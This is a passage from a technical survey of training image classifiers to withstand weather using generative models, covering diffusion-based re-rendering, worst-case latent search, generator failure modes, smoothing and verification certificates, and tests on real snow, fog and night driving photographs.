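The search uses ten gradient steps on CIFAR-10, the same number as MAT. It mainly needs more memory, because each image has its own δ. For EDSR, one δ is 5.48 megabytes, so a batch of 1,024 images would need 5.6 gigabytes for δ. If each δ had only eight numbers, the same batch would need about 33 kilobytes. Calian and colleagues therefore process eight images at a time on each chip for CIFAR-10 and one at a time for ImageNet. For ImageNet they also reduced the training images to 128 by 128 pixels and the search to three steps.

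### Re-rendering a photograph with a diffusion model

In symbols, the N denoising steps of a diffusion model lead from noise, x_N, to a finished image, x_0:

x_n = x_{n+1} − (1/N) · u(x_{n+1}, (n+1)/N)

The network u estimates the direction from the image towards the noise, and each step moves the image a short distance the other way. To edit an existing photograph, a program can run these steps in reverse. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) describes a common version, DDIM inversion, as a deterministic way to map a clean image to its latent. The program then changes the latent and denoises it again. With a model that accepts text, it could instead denoise the unchanged latent with a new prompt, such as "a stop sign in heavy snow".

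Diffusion inversion is also inexact. To reverse a step exactly, the program would need the value of u at the noisier image x_{n+1}, which it has not computed yet, so it uses the value at x_n instead. The errors accumulate, and using fewer steps makes each one larger. The program can also stop partway to full noise, which preserves more of the sign but leaves less room to change the weather.

The starting noise has as many numbers as the image or compressed image that the model works on, and none of them stands for the amount of snow. One could search the noise, the text prompt or the network's weights. If the search uses gradients, the program has to trace the loss back through every denoising step:

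∂loss/∂x_N = ∂loss/∂x_0 · ∂x_0/∂x_1 · ∂x_1/∂x_2 · … · ∂x_{N−1}/∂x_N

Dou, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *You Only Look One Step* why this is difficult. A diffusion model typically takes tens to hundreds of steps, and the program has to store the network's intermediate results from all of them. Recomputing those results when they are needed saves memory but takes more time. The gradient can also explode or vanish because it is multiplied by a factor at each step. Over 50 steps, a factor of 1.1 would make it about 117 times as large, and a factor of 0.9 would shrink it to about half a percent of its original size.

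Their remedy starts by writing all the steps as a single sum:

x_0 = x_N − (1/N) · [ u(x_N, 1) + u(x_{N−1}, (N−1)/N) + … + u(x_1, 1/N) ]

When searching over the noise x_N, one can treat the later images x_{N−1} to x_1 as fixed. Then only the first term in the brackets depends on x_N, so computing the gradient takes one backward pass through the network instead of N. This gradient is approximate because changing x_N also changes the later images.

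Dou and colleagues report that this reduces computation by about 90% and often gives better results than the full gradient. The program still has to run every denoising step forwards to produce the image, so ten search steps with a 50-step model require 500 forward passes. They apply the method to several tasks, including making images that fool a classifier, but do not use it to train classifiers for bad weather.

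### Cheaper ways to search a diffusion model

The simplest way to reduce computation is to use fewer denoising steps. A model that needs four steps instead of 50 requires 92% fewer network passes per image, although it may follow the original photograph less closely.

A search over text prompts needs no gradients. Someone could write a list of 60 prompts by combining five kinds of weather, four times of day and three levels of severity, then try ten for each image and keep the rendering with the highest loss. This is MRT with a list of prompts in place of Δ. Its advantage is that people can read the list, remove a prompt such as "a sign buried in snow", and see which conditions produce the highest loss. But a prompt controls severity only roughly, and the generative model may change the sign along with the weather.

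A program could also apply gradient ascent to the prompt's embedding, the list of numbers into which the model converts the text. This allows finer changes, but the search may end at numbers that do not correspond to any words, so it would need a limit, as a search over δ does.

Searching only among renderings stored before training, which is also possible with MUNIT, reduces computation the most. With ten gradient steps per image, a 50-step model and 100 epochs on the 19,610 CURE-TSR images, the full search would take about 1.1 billion forward passes and almost as many backward passes. Generating 20 random renderings of each image in advance would take about 20 million forward passes in total. Twenty renderings per image would miss many conditions, but this is probably the most practical form of search for a large diffusion model.

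Searching with models that re-render driving videos would take even more compute, because they have to process many frames and keep the weather consistent between them. One prompt or one δ would have to apply to the whole clip. For a classifier that takes single images as input, much of this compute would go to near-duplicate frames.

### Finding failures and training on them

*TRAIL* (2025) describes an attack that searches for images a classifier gets wrong. Adversarial training would also require training the classifier on those images. The attack adjusts the weights of a diffusion model for a given image until the output misleads a classifier, while a second loss keeps the output close to the original in average squared pixel difference. This loss discourages the large pixel changes that snow and darkness cause, so the method suits subtle attacks better than weather.

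In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) train classifiers without searching the diffusion model. They add between 1 million and 50 million generated images to CIFAR-10 and also train the classifier to produce features similar to those inside the diffusion model. During training, they still search for small pixel noise, with a budget of 8/255. They report consistent gains in accuracy on clean and attacked images, but their generated images are extra training examples, not the same scenes in different weather.

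None of these three diffusion papers searches for difficult weather while the classifier trains and updates the classifier on what the search finds. The case for doing so with diffusion models therefore rests on results from smaller generators, where random sampling often worked nearly as well as search.

The table below compares the designs, with MUNIT for reference. The compute figures are passes through the generator for one image in one training step, assuming ten search steps for MUNIT, AdA and diffusion, and 50 denoising steps per diffusion image.

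| Generator | Search variable | Data needed | Cost per training step | Main risk to the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUNIT with MAT | 2 or 8 style numbers | Two unlabelled collections, one per condition | 11 forward, 10 backward | Different mixes of classes in the collections |
| StyleGAN with AdvMix | 5,120 fine-style numbers | One large pool of images | Up to 41 forward, 35 backward, after inversion | Lost detail, or a label that depends on colour |
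| Image-to-image network with AdA | 59,000 to 2.2 million weights | General images, no target weather | 11 forward, 10 backward | Strong blur or colour shifts |
| Diffusion, full gradient | Noise or prompt embedding | A pretrained model | 550 forward, 500 backward | The model redraws the object |
| Diffusion, one-step gradient | Noise | A pretrained model | 550 forward, 10 backward | The model redraws the object |
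| Diffusion, ten prompts | Text | A pretrained model that accepts text | 500 forward | The prompt changes more than the weather |

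## Generator errors and the limits of guarantees

Every generator sometimes renders an image badly. Random sampling uses bad renderings about as often as the generator produces them. A search for high loss selects images that the classifier gets wrong, which often include bad renderings, so it can turn a small fault in the generator into a large one in the training data.

Suppose stop signs and yield signs are equally common, and the generator renders both correctly except in 1% of the nuisance space, where every stop sign comes out as a snowy yield sign. These images keep the label "stop" and have the highest loss. With MDA, about 1% of the training images that look like snowy yield signs are mislabeled, which a classifier can easily tolerate. With MRT, which trains on the worst of ten draws for each image, about 9% are mislabeled. A perfect search would turn every stop sign into a snowy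 yield sign, so half of the images that look like snowy yield signs would have the label "stop".

The problem can also get worse during training. A sign in dense but readable snow has a high loss only until the classifier learns to recognise it. If the snow hides the sign completely, the classifier can only guess. With 14 equally common classes, the best guess gives each class a probability of 1/14 and has a loss of 2.64. A search will therefore keep selecting hidden signs after the loss on readable ones has fallen.

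With more gradient steps, MAT may find more bad renderings, which may partly explain why it became less accurate on bright house numbers when Robey and colleagues increased the number of steps.

### Hidden signs, artefacts and missing weather

A rendering can hide what the label describes, for example by covering the sign with snow. The classifier then learns to give low-confidence predictions when there is that much snow, which is reasonable. But it may also memorise the background of each training photograph, which is useless on a new road. A worse error is for the generator to change the sign into a different one while the image keeps its original label, because the classifier then learns a wrong answer.

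A rendering can also contain an artefact that no weather produces, such as a grid of purple dots across the sky. If the sign is still readable, the label is correct, and the main harm is that training is wasted on teaching the classifier to ignore a pattern that won't appear in real images. The artefact does more harm if it depends on the class. If the dots appear only around octagonal signs, the classifier can learn to predict "stop" from the dots, and this shortcut fails in real snow.

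Finally, the perturbation set may omit a real condition. Wet snow can stick to the lower half of a sign, but a generator that has only learned falling flakes cannot render this. Training then never includes such images, and no search over δ will find them, so the training loss and robust accuracy can both look excellent. If the generator can render wet snow but Δ excludes it, a larger Δ would help, but it could also admit more hidden signs and artefacts.

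People can spot hidden signs and artefacts by looking at renderings. To find weather that the generator fails to produce, they need to compare its output with real photographs, as in the necessary subset test for paired images.

### A low average error can hide a large one

Wong and Kolter use a simple function to show why good average performance does not rule out terrible renderings. Let δ be a single number, and let the generator's error at δ be

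s(δ) = max(0, a − a³·|δ|)

This error is a spike of height a and width 2/a², and is zero elsewhere. If δ comes from a unit Gaussian, the average error is about 0.4/a, so as a grows, the average goes to zero while the worst error grows without bound. At a = 100, for example, the worst error is 100 and the average is 0.004. Training a CVAE reduces an average error, so it need not remove such spikes.

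Real pixel values are bounded, so the error of a real image is bounded too. A very narrow spike in the error is also hard for a gradient search to find, because the error around it is flat. Generators probably cause more trouble where their error rises gradually towards the edge of Δ, since a search can follow that slope.

To measure how far the images in a perturbation set can stray from a real one, Wong and Kolter define the over-approximation error:

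OAE(x, x̃) = max_{‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε} ‖G(x, δ) − x̃‖²

Here x̃ is the real changed version of x, and the search takes 50 gradient steps from a random start. The table gives their results, averaged over test pairs, for handwritten digits they rotated, rescaled and moved. The rows differ in how many changed copies of each digit the generator trained on.

| Changed copies per digit | Best code | Random codes | Worst code found |
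|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.10 | 0.61 | 1.34 |
| Five | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Unlimited | 0.11 | 0.54 | 1.03 |

Mean squared error cannot exceed 1 if all pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so these errors are probably on a different brightness scale and can only be compared with each other. With one copy per digit, the best code was as good as with an unlimited supply, but the worst was 30% further from the real image. A test that measures only the best code would miss this difference.

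A high over-approximation error does not prove that a rendering is bad. If x̃ is a digit turned to the left, a perfect rendering of the same digit turned to the right also has a large error. Wong and Kolter make this point and do not treat a low value as a goal. The measure roughly indicates how far the set extends, but someone still has to look at the worst images. The search may also miss the true maximum, so the real value could be higher.

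The lighting generators show a similar gap between average and worst error. As the image size rose from 125 by 187 to 500 by 750 pixels, the average error of random codes stayed near 0.05, but the worst error found rose from 0.13 to 0.33. The radius of the set also grew from 17 to 21, which may account for part of the rise. The published column headings for these errors appear to be swapped, since they make the average larger than the maximum.

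### Training with unfinished generators

To test how much the quality of the generator matters, Robey and colleagues trained a MUNIT generator to turn low-contrast house numbers into high-contrast ones and saved copies after 10, 100, 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 iterations. They then used each copy to train classifiers with MRT, with ten draws and five runs per copy.

Classifiers were more accurate on real high-contrast pictures when the generator had been trained for longer. After 10 iterations, the generator produced only noise, and classifiers trained with it did about as well as those trained the ordinary way. After 4,000 iterations, it changed the contrast while keeping the digits intact, and classifiers trained with it were much more accurate.

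This is direct evidence that the gains come from what the generator has learned, not just from adding altered images to the training set. But the experiment covers only one change on one dataset, and all the copies are the same kind of network at different stages of training. A finished generator with rare faults is a different problem from an unfinished one that renders everything badly. The experiment also used only MRT, so it does not show whether a flawed generator harms a gradient search more than it harms random sampling. Robey and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees a learned generator reflects natural conditions.

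### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to limit Δ. In Wong and Kolter's lighting experiment, shadows began to hide objects when the search could use the full radius, so a smaller radius would have kept the labels more reliable. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues' rain results also support a limit, because training on milder rain gave higher accuracy in the heaviest rain. However, a limit on δ is only a rough way to keep signs readable, because the same δ may leave a large sign clear and hide a small one. A limit strict enough for the small sign would remove useful snow from images of the large one.

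Another option is to train the generator with losses that discourage bad renderings. MUNIT's content reconstruction loss does this, and removing it made the translated shoes much worse. An identity loss penalises the generator for changing a picture that already shows the target weather, which discourages needless changes to colour and shape. Such losses improve typical renderings but cannot guarantee that every rendering is good. In the brain-scan experiment of Cohen and colleagues, CycleGAN added and removed tumours despite its cycle-consistency loss. These losses are also averages over the training data, so they can stay low while a few values of δ produce very bad images.

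A program could also discard renderings that a second model cannot label, but a suitable second model is hard to find. One trained only on clear pictures will fail in heavy snow and discard the images that the classifier most needs. One that can read signs in heavy snow may be better used as the classifier, unless it is too slow.

People are better judges, but they can inspect only a sample of the nearly two million renderings that 100 passes through the CURE-TSR training images produce. If someone finds no unreadable signs among 300 random renderings, the true share of unreadable signs is below 1% with 95% confidence. That is good enough for MDA, but a strong search could still find the few that remain, so for MRT and MAT people should inspect the images that the search selects. Wu and colleagues, who propose a similar check for verification errors, add that an error caused by the generator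 can show where it needs more training data. They leave building and testing such a procedure to future work.

Keeping clean images in the loss protects the classifier's accuracy in clear weather. Results with unfinished generators support this indirectly. Even when the generators produced pure noise, the classifier did about as well as with ordinary training, probably because half of its training images were still clean. Repeating the experiment without the clean images would test this explanation. However, clean images do not correct wrong labels on snowy ones, so a classifier could remain accurate in clear weather while learning to confuse signs in snow.

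### Certificates from noisy votes

None of these safeguards proves that the classifier will answer correctly. Robust accuracy does not either, because the attacker's search may have missed an error. A certificate proves that the answer stays the same for every δ in some region.

Randomised smoothing, one way to obtain a certificate, runs the classifier on many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. It was first used on pixel noise. *TSS* (2020) explains that pixel noise does not work for changes such as rotation, which, like snow or darkness, move an image too far in pixel space. According to *GSmooth*, the first extensions beyond pixel noise covered only simple changes such as shifting and rotating a picture.

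Wong and Kolter add the noise to δ instead. They train the classifier on images that the generator renders with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate of δ. To certify the answer for an image x, the program then does the following:

1. It renders x with 100 random values of δ and finds the classifier's most common answer.
2. It renders x another 10,000 times and counts how often the classifier gives that answer.
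3. From this count, it calculates a lower bound p on the true probability of the answer, with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is above one half, it returns the answer with a certified radius. Otherwise it abstains.

The radius is

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The formula works because moving the centre of the noise by a distance r can reduce the probability of the winning answer only to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). As long as r is less than R, this is above one half and the answer still wins the vote.

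For example, suppose σ is 1.22 and the classifier labels 9,000 of the 10,000 renderings "stop sign". The lower bound p is about 0.89, Φ⁻¹(0.89) is about 1.23, and the radius is 1.22 × 1.23 = 1.5. Unless the sample was misleading, which has a 0.1% chance, the vote will remain "stop sign" if the centre of the noise moves by less than 1.5 in any direction. Even if the classifier labels all 10,000 renderings "stop sign", p is only 0.9993 and the radius is 3.9.

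Wong and Kolter applied this to their CIFAR-10 corruptions. The table gives percentages of test images.

| Noise level σ | Accuracy on corrupted images | Certified at radius 2.7 | Certified at radius 3.9 | Certified at radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 92.5 | 34.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1.22 | 92.6 | 66.1 | 15.3 | 0.0 |
| 3.19 | 84.7 | 86.7 | 39.4 | 0.0 |

At the two lower noise levels, accuracy was about two points higher than with MDA or MAT on corrupted images, but about six points lower on unseen corruptions. The 86.7% in the bottom row is doubtful because it equals that classifier's accuracy on clean images, which would mean that every correct answer had a certificate at radius 2.7.

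The certificates are also of little use for weather, because a radius of 3.9 leaves out most of this generator's snow, frost and fog. No image had a certificate at a radius of 10.2.

Larger radii are difficult to certify when δ has many dimensions. In k dimensions, a typical noise vector has length σ√k, while 10,000 samples can certify a radius of at most 3.2σ. Wong and Kolter give the typical length at their highest noise level, σ = 3.19, as about 23. But their network has roughly 500 latent numbers, so 23 matches σ = 1, and the length at σ = 3.19 should be about 71, far outside the perturbation set's radius of 28. The vote would then depend on images from a region where the generator has had almost no training. Smoothing may suit MUNIT better, because its δ has only eight numbers and a typical noise vector has length 2.8σ, which is below the 3.2σ limit.

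On real rooms under changing light, the smoothed model labelled 30.7% of pixels correctly, 11 percentage points below the 41.7% for MAT without certificates. The smoothed model had certificates for only 12.4% of pixels at a radius that covers half of the lighting changes.

Adding different amounts of noise to different coordinates can make better use of the same number of samples. *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (2022) outlines this for chosen directions in a GAN's latent space, such as those that change one feature of a face. The certified region is then an ellipsoid instead of a ball. For weather, the region could cover a wide range of brightness and a narrower range of snow cover.

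More recent work still finds only limited certificates in latent space. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) uses bird images and noise levels from 0.01 to 0.30 to compare an ordinary classifier with one that first identifies named features and then uses them to choose the species. The ordinary classifier generally had larger certified radii, but the paper limits this finding to images in the form the generator produces.

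### Formal verification through the generator

Smoothing certifies a vote over thousands of renderings. Formal verification can certify the classifier itself, with no chance of a misleading sample. Wu and colleagues treat the generator G and the classifier f as one network, Q(δ) = f(G(x, δ)), and try to prove that

‖δ‖₂ ≤ r implies that Q(δ) gives the right label

Joining the generator and classifier turns a question about weather into a kind that existing verification programs can handle, but the combined network is harder to analyse. The generators apply a sigmoid, which is a curved function, to every output value. That means 784 sigmoids for a digit and 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels would need 150,528.

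Approximating these curves more tightly near false counterexamples slightly increased the average radius that the program could prove. In one test on slanted digits, the radius rose from 0.139 to 0.157, and the average time rose from 8 to 84 seconds. In a test on fog, the radius rose from 0.273 to 0.287.

The proofs also become much harder as the radius grows. For an ordinarily trained digit classifier, the program verified 76 of 100 images against slanting at a radius of 0.1, four at 0.2 and none at 0.5. Robustness to brightness changes was easier to prove, with 99 images verified at 0.1 and 89 at 0.5.

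Even the largest of these radii covers only a small part of the changes the generator can produce. The ball is centred on the generator's average change, so a small ball contains images with nearly average fog rather than the full range from clear air to thick fog. If δ had only two numbers, a ball of radius 0.5 would contain 12% of the generator's normal range of codes, and a ball of radius 0.1 would contain 0.5%. With more numbers, these shares would be smaller.

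Wu and colleagues also compared four ways of training a digit classifier. The table gives accuracy on slanted digits from the generator, and the share of 500 correctly classified images that the program could verify at a radius of 0.1. Invariant risk minimisation looks for features that work equally well across several training sets.

| Training | Accuracy on generated slants | Verified |
|---|---|---|
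| Ordinary training | 71.6 | 62.4 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 78.7 | 37.0 |
| Norm-bounded training | 79.5 | 73.8 |
| MDA | 96.5 | 86.6 |

MDA did best on both measures, as expected, since it was the only method that trained on the generator's images. Invariant risk minimisation and norm-bounded training had almost the same accuracy, but the program verified twice as many images for norm-bounded training. Wu and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a poor guide to robustness. That is plausible, but the program may also have run out of time more often on one of the two networks.

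Later work has tried to reduce the computation such proofs require. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) reshapes the latent space so that each kind of change, such as a different hairstyle, has its own direction. The program then checks movement along chosen directions, which the paper claims reduces the complexity from exponential to polynomial. It also claims the first complete certification for such changes, meaning that the method loses no precision through loose approximation. The approach would suit weather only if a generator could give snow a direction that changes nothing else.

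The standard test problem has stayed small. The reports on a yearly contest for verification programs, *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) and *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), both describe the same benchmark for learned changes, which uses slanted MNIST digits.

### From generated images to photographs

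Both kinds of certificate cover only images that G can make. If wet snow is missing from the perturbation set, a classifier can have a perfect certificate yet fail on every sign with wet snow. A poor generator can make certificates easier to obtain. If G ignored δ and always returned the same light snow, one correct answer would certify the classifier for every δ. If G covered the sign completely, a certificate would prove only that the classifier still answers "stop" when no sign is visible.

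Certified radii from different generators also can't be compared, because each generator has its own scale for δ. Halving every coordinate and adjusting the generator to match would halve the radius without changing the images.

Extending a certificate to a real photograph also requires proving that the classifier's prediction does not change between the photograph and the nearest image in the certified region. With Wong and Kolter's CIFAR-10 generator, even the best latent codes typically produced images that differed from the photograph by more than twice what a limit of 8/255 per pixel allows.

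A smoothing certificate is also hard to use on the road. It starts from a known clear image x and a generator that adds weather to it. A camera in a snowstorm records only the snowy picture, so the program lacks the clear image and the value of δ it would need to repeat the certified vote.

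## Tests on real snow, rain, fog and darkness

So far, every snow, rain and fog score for MDA, MRT and MAT comes from pictures that software altered. Only tests on photographs taken in real bad weather can show whether the classifiers' gains carry over.

### The sceptical case

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 settings to see whether models that are robust to artificial changes are also robust to natural ones. The artificial changes included small pixel attacks and 38 scripted corruptions, such as snow and fog. For natural changes they used only unmodified pictures, such as a newly collected copy of the ImageNet test set (ImageNetV2), objects in unfamiliar scenes, and neighbouring video frames.

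Accurate models tend to be accurate everywhere, so a high score on a hard test set may simply come from a better model. To remove this effect, Taori and colleagues fitted a curve β that predicts an ordinary model's accuracy on the changed pictures, acc₂, from its accuracy on the standard ones, acc₁. The effective robustness of a model f is its distance above that curve:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

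Relative robustness is the plain gain on the changed pictures when a training method turns f into f′:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

Suppose ordinary models that score 80% on standard pictures score 70% on changed ones, and those that score 85% score 76%. A new method raises a model from 80% to 85% on standard pictures and from 70% to 77% on changed ones. Its relative robustness is 7 points, the model's total gain on changed pictures. Its effective robustness is 1 point, because an ordinary model that scores 85% on standard pictures would already score 76% on changed ones. A method is useful only if both numbers are positive.

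Few methods made models more accurate on natural test sets than their standard test accuracy predicted, a gain called effective robustness. Among models that used extra data or a robustness method, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For pixel attacks, the correlation was −0.05. Only training on much larger and more varied image collections helped on several natural test sets, and it did not help reliably. One network trained this way was 2.1 points above its predicted accuracy, while another, trained on 300 million images, was 0.23 points below.

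None of the natural test sets was about weather, which weakens this as evidence against learned weather. Robustness averaged over many corruptions did not carry over to unrelated changes, but a generator trained on snow is meant to help in snow. There was also an exception, a network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix that scored 11.2 points above the curve on drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects.

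The argument for controlling for standard accuracy is harder to dismiss. Robey and colleagues didn't report the standard accuracy of their ImageNet-C classifiers, so nobody can calculate the classifiers' effective robustness.

### Comparing rendered and real weather across models

A later comparison, *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025), did use real weather. It studied semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class such as road or pedestrian to every pixel. The team tested many networks trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs, on scripted corruptions at severity 3 and on ACDC, a set of street photographs taken in fog, rain and snow and at night, with a label for every pixel.

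The usual score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). A class's intersection over union is the number of pixels marked as that class in both the prediction and the label, divided by the number marked as that class in at least one of them. The mIoU is the average over classes.

| Rendered test | Real test | Correlation between scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all corruptions | ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
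| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that researchers do not need to photograph bad weather, and *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) repeats the claim. The fog and night results contradict it. The brightness script makes pictures brighter, so it is not a good stand-in for night, and the scripted fog does not thicken with distance as real fog does. Oddly, rendered frost predicts performance in real fog better than rendered fog does.

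These correlations use raw scores, so some of the agreement must come from better networks scoring higher on both tests. Taori and colleagues removed that effect, so both results can be true. Rendered snow may be good enough for choosing between networks, but a correlation across networks does not show that training a network on rendered snow improves its performance in real snow.

### Training on generated weather

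In *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025) drove through scenes in the driving simulator CARLA and replayed each one in fog, in rain and at night to get exactly matched pairs of images. A diffusion model made some of the images more realistic and added snow, which CARLA lacks. They trained an image translator mostly on these pairs, then used it to turn the clear photographs in ACDC into bad-weather ones. They drew the simulator's weather settings at random from fixed ranges and did not search for hard cases.

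They then trained a segmentation network on clear ACDC photographs plus one of several additions. The scores are mIoU in percent on real photographs, and the averages over the four bad conditions are calculated from the published scores. The generated set also included the hand-made edits, which were sequences of colour shifts, darkening, blur and drawn raindrops or snowflakes.

| Added to clear photographs | Fog | Rain | Night | Snow | Average of the four | Clear |
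|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.5 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 77.0 | 74.2 | 78.6 |
| Hand-made edits | 83.3 | 79.5 | 60.6 | 77.8 | 75.3 | 78.2 |
| Generated weather and edits | 83.4 | 79.0 | 60.5 | 77.9 | 75.2 | 81.7 |
| Real bad-weather photographs | 85.5 | 82.4 | 62.1 | 82.5 | 78.1 | 78.8 |

Shapiro and colleagues emphasise a gain of 1.39 points across all conditions, including clear weather. Almost half of it comes from the clear photographs, where the score rose by 3.15 points. In bad weather, the generated pictures added nothing to the gain from the hand-made edits. Training on real photographs raised the score about four times as much as either, but those photographs also included new streets and objects, so more realistic weather doesn't fully explain the larger gain.

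Object detection gave a similar result. In bad weather, average precision was 33.3% with hand-made edits, 33.9% with the best generator and 39.1% with real bad-weather photographs.

The best result for generated images is in detecting pedestrians at night. George, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles*, adapted a one-step diffusion model to turn day photographs into night ones. They used the EuroCity Persons collection, which covers 31 European cities, and tested two detectors on its real night photographs. They scored the detectors by log-average miss rate, which is the share of pedestrians missed, averaged over several false-alarm rates. Lower is better.

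| Training | Pedestron | YOLO |
|---|---|---|
| Day photographs only | 20% | 19% |
| Then generated night | 16% | 18% |
| Then generated night and some real night | 14% | 17% |
| Then all real night photographs | 14% | 16% |

Generated pictures alone closed two thirds of the gap between day-only and full night training for Pedestron, and one point of the three-point gap for YOLO. George and colleagues made one night version of each picture and did not search for difficult versions.

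Some of the improvement may have other causes. Both detectors received further training that the day-only baseline they started from did not. No detector was trained on the same small number of real night photographs without the generated ones, so it is unclear how much the generated pictures contributed to the 14%. Pedestron matched full night training on all pedestrians when the real photographs numbered 20% of the generated set. That 20% could be a large part of all the real night photographs available, because EuroCity Persons has far fewer night photographs than day ones. The generator also learned what night looks like from the same collection that supplied the test photographs.

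### Fog that did not carry over

Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, got a negative result with much more data. They added fog to clear photographs from the Waymo driving collection, using a neural network's distance estimates and the same optical formula as Fauzan and Surya. One training set had a fixed visibility of 150 metres, and another mixed visibilities from 50 to 300 metres. They did no search, although visibility would be an easy δ to search over.

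On real fog, a detector trained only on clear photographs scored 0.0653 out of 1 for detection (mAP). Detectors trained on fixed-density fog scored 0.0630, and those trained on mixed fog scored 0.0590. Each figure is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 0.001 or less, so the decline with mixed fog is probably real. Testing only on rendered fog of fixed density would have missed the difference between the two kinds of fog training, because both scored 0.319 there.

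All three scores on real fog are so low that fog alone cannot explain them. The foggy photographs come from another collection, with different cameras and roads. A detector trained on real foggy photographs from that collection scored 0.2553 on the collection's test set, but its training also covered those cameras and roads.

Mohamed and Huang then trained on rendered fog before training on real fog. With the usual learning rate, this lowered the score from 0.2553 for real fog alone to 0.2450 with fixed fog and 0.2487 with mixed fog. Ten times that rate raised the scores to 0.2567 and 0.2610. However, they chose the higher rate using test set results and compared it with the same real-only score, so even this small gain could come from tuning.

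In the same experiments, more convincing fog did not produce a better detector. When 22 people compared pairs of foggy pictures, they preferred Mohamed and Huang's fog to an older version 93% of the time. But in a comparison that used the same distance estimates for both, detectors trained first on the older fog scored 0.2787 on real fog, and those trained first on the newer mixed fog scored 0.2720, a difference within the variation between runs. A discriminator that rewards convincing snow may therefore not reward what improves a classifier.

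Other results are also uneven. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) describes earlier work in which fully generated driving scenes improved detection in real bad weather, while simple overlays did little or made it worse. *WeatherDG* (2024), which uses diffusion-made weather, reports a lead of more than 10% over the next-best method on ACDC, but this compares whole methods and doesn't isolate the effect of the generated images. In *Style Transfer with Diffusion Models for Synthetic-to-Real Domain Adaptation* (2025), generated images raised one network's score by 4.41 points on Cityscapes, which shows ordinary conditions, but by only 1.93 on ACDC. Shapiro and colleagues also found a larger gain in ordinary conditions.

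Larger pretrained networks have probably helped more than generated weather. Shapiro and colleagues list adaptation methods from 2022 that trained on unlabelled bad-weather photographs from ACDC and scored between 56% and 65% on its test set. REIN, which adds small trainable parts to a large pretrained network, scored 77.6% without any of those photographs. Adding Shapiro and colleagues' generated weather raised REIN's score to 78.57%. Taori and colleagues similarly found that large, varied collections of training images helped most reliably.

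### When every pixel has a label

*Model-Based Robust Adaptive Semantic Segmentation* extends the training of Robey and colleagues from classification to segmentation, under the name MRTAdapt. A natural way to write the worst-case objective for segmentation is to average the loss over the N pixels of an image:

min_w E[ max_{δ ∈ Δ} (1/N) Σ_p loss_p(G(x, δ), y_p; w) ]

Here y_p is the correct class of pixel p. G now has to preserve the class of every pixel, not just the identity of one sign. Suppose a pedestrian is 10 pixels wide and 30 high, and the generator shifts the figure two pixels to the right. A single class label for the whole picture would still be correct, but the segmentation labels would now mark 60 pixels of background as pedestrian and 60 pixels of pedestrian as background. Even a perfect prediction for the new picture would have an overlap of only 0.67 with the old pedestrian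 label.

Detection tolerates small shifts better because its labels are boxes. An overlap of 0.67 still counts as a match under the common threshold of 0.5, but a four-pixel shift lowers the overlap to 0.43, and the correct box counts as a miss.

A search for high loss would favour values of δ that move edges, because no network can predict labels that are in the wrong place. MUNIT is a risky generator here because its content code has a quarter of the picture's resolution in each direction, so the decoder has to reconstruct the exact position of every edge.

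Averaging the loss over pixels also gives small objects little weight. In a picture of two million pixels, the pedestrian's 300 pixels make up 0.015% of the loss. The search would mostly find weather that makes roads, buildings and sky hard to recognise, even if some other δ hides the pedestrian completely. Giving each class equal weight in the search would help.

*Do We Need Perfect Data?* (2025) assumes that generated pictures will not match their labels exactly, and trains the network to keep its predictions uncertain near object boundaries. Most designers instead try to keep the objects in place. Text-guided editing can also add objects that have no label. *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025) shows examples of this in driving pictures, along with corrected versions.

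In one version of their generator, Shapiro and colleagues blend each diffusion image with the simulator's original, with a separate weight for each class of object. Buildings are 90% diffusion image, pedestrians 30% and cars 10%. This protects the outlines of cars, but it gives the objects that matter most in traffic the least realistic weather.

George and colleagues run a fixed pedestrian detector on every generated night picture while training the generator, and penalise the generator when the detector no longer finds people at their labelled positions. This is a sensible way to protect labels, but it discourages the generator from making the pictures that a worst-case search is supposed to find, in which the detector misses a person whom a careful human could see. For example, the detector may miss a person in dark clothes beyond the headlights.

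### What a decisive test needs

The studies above show that training on generated pictures sometimes helps in real bad weather, but none compares random sampling with a worst-case search. To find out which works better, a test could train the same classifier with MDA, MRT and MAT, using one frozen generator and several random seeds, and score all the results on real photographs.

Those photographs should be graded by severity. A roadside instrument can measure visibility in fog and light at dusk. Snow is harder to grade, but people could estimate how much of each sign it hides. They should also try to name the sign without seeing a clear picture of it, because a classifier should not lose points on signs that nobody can read. Taori and colleagues preferred human-checked test sets for much the same reason.

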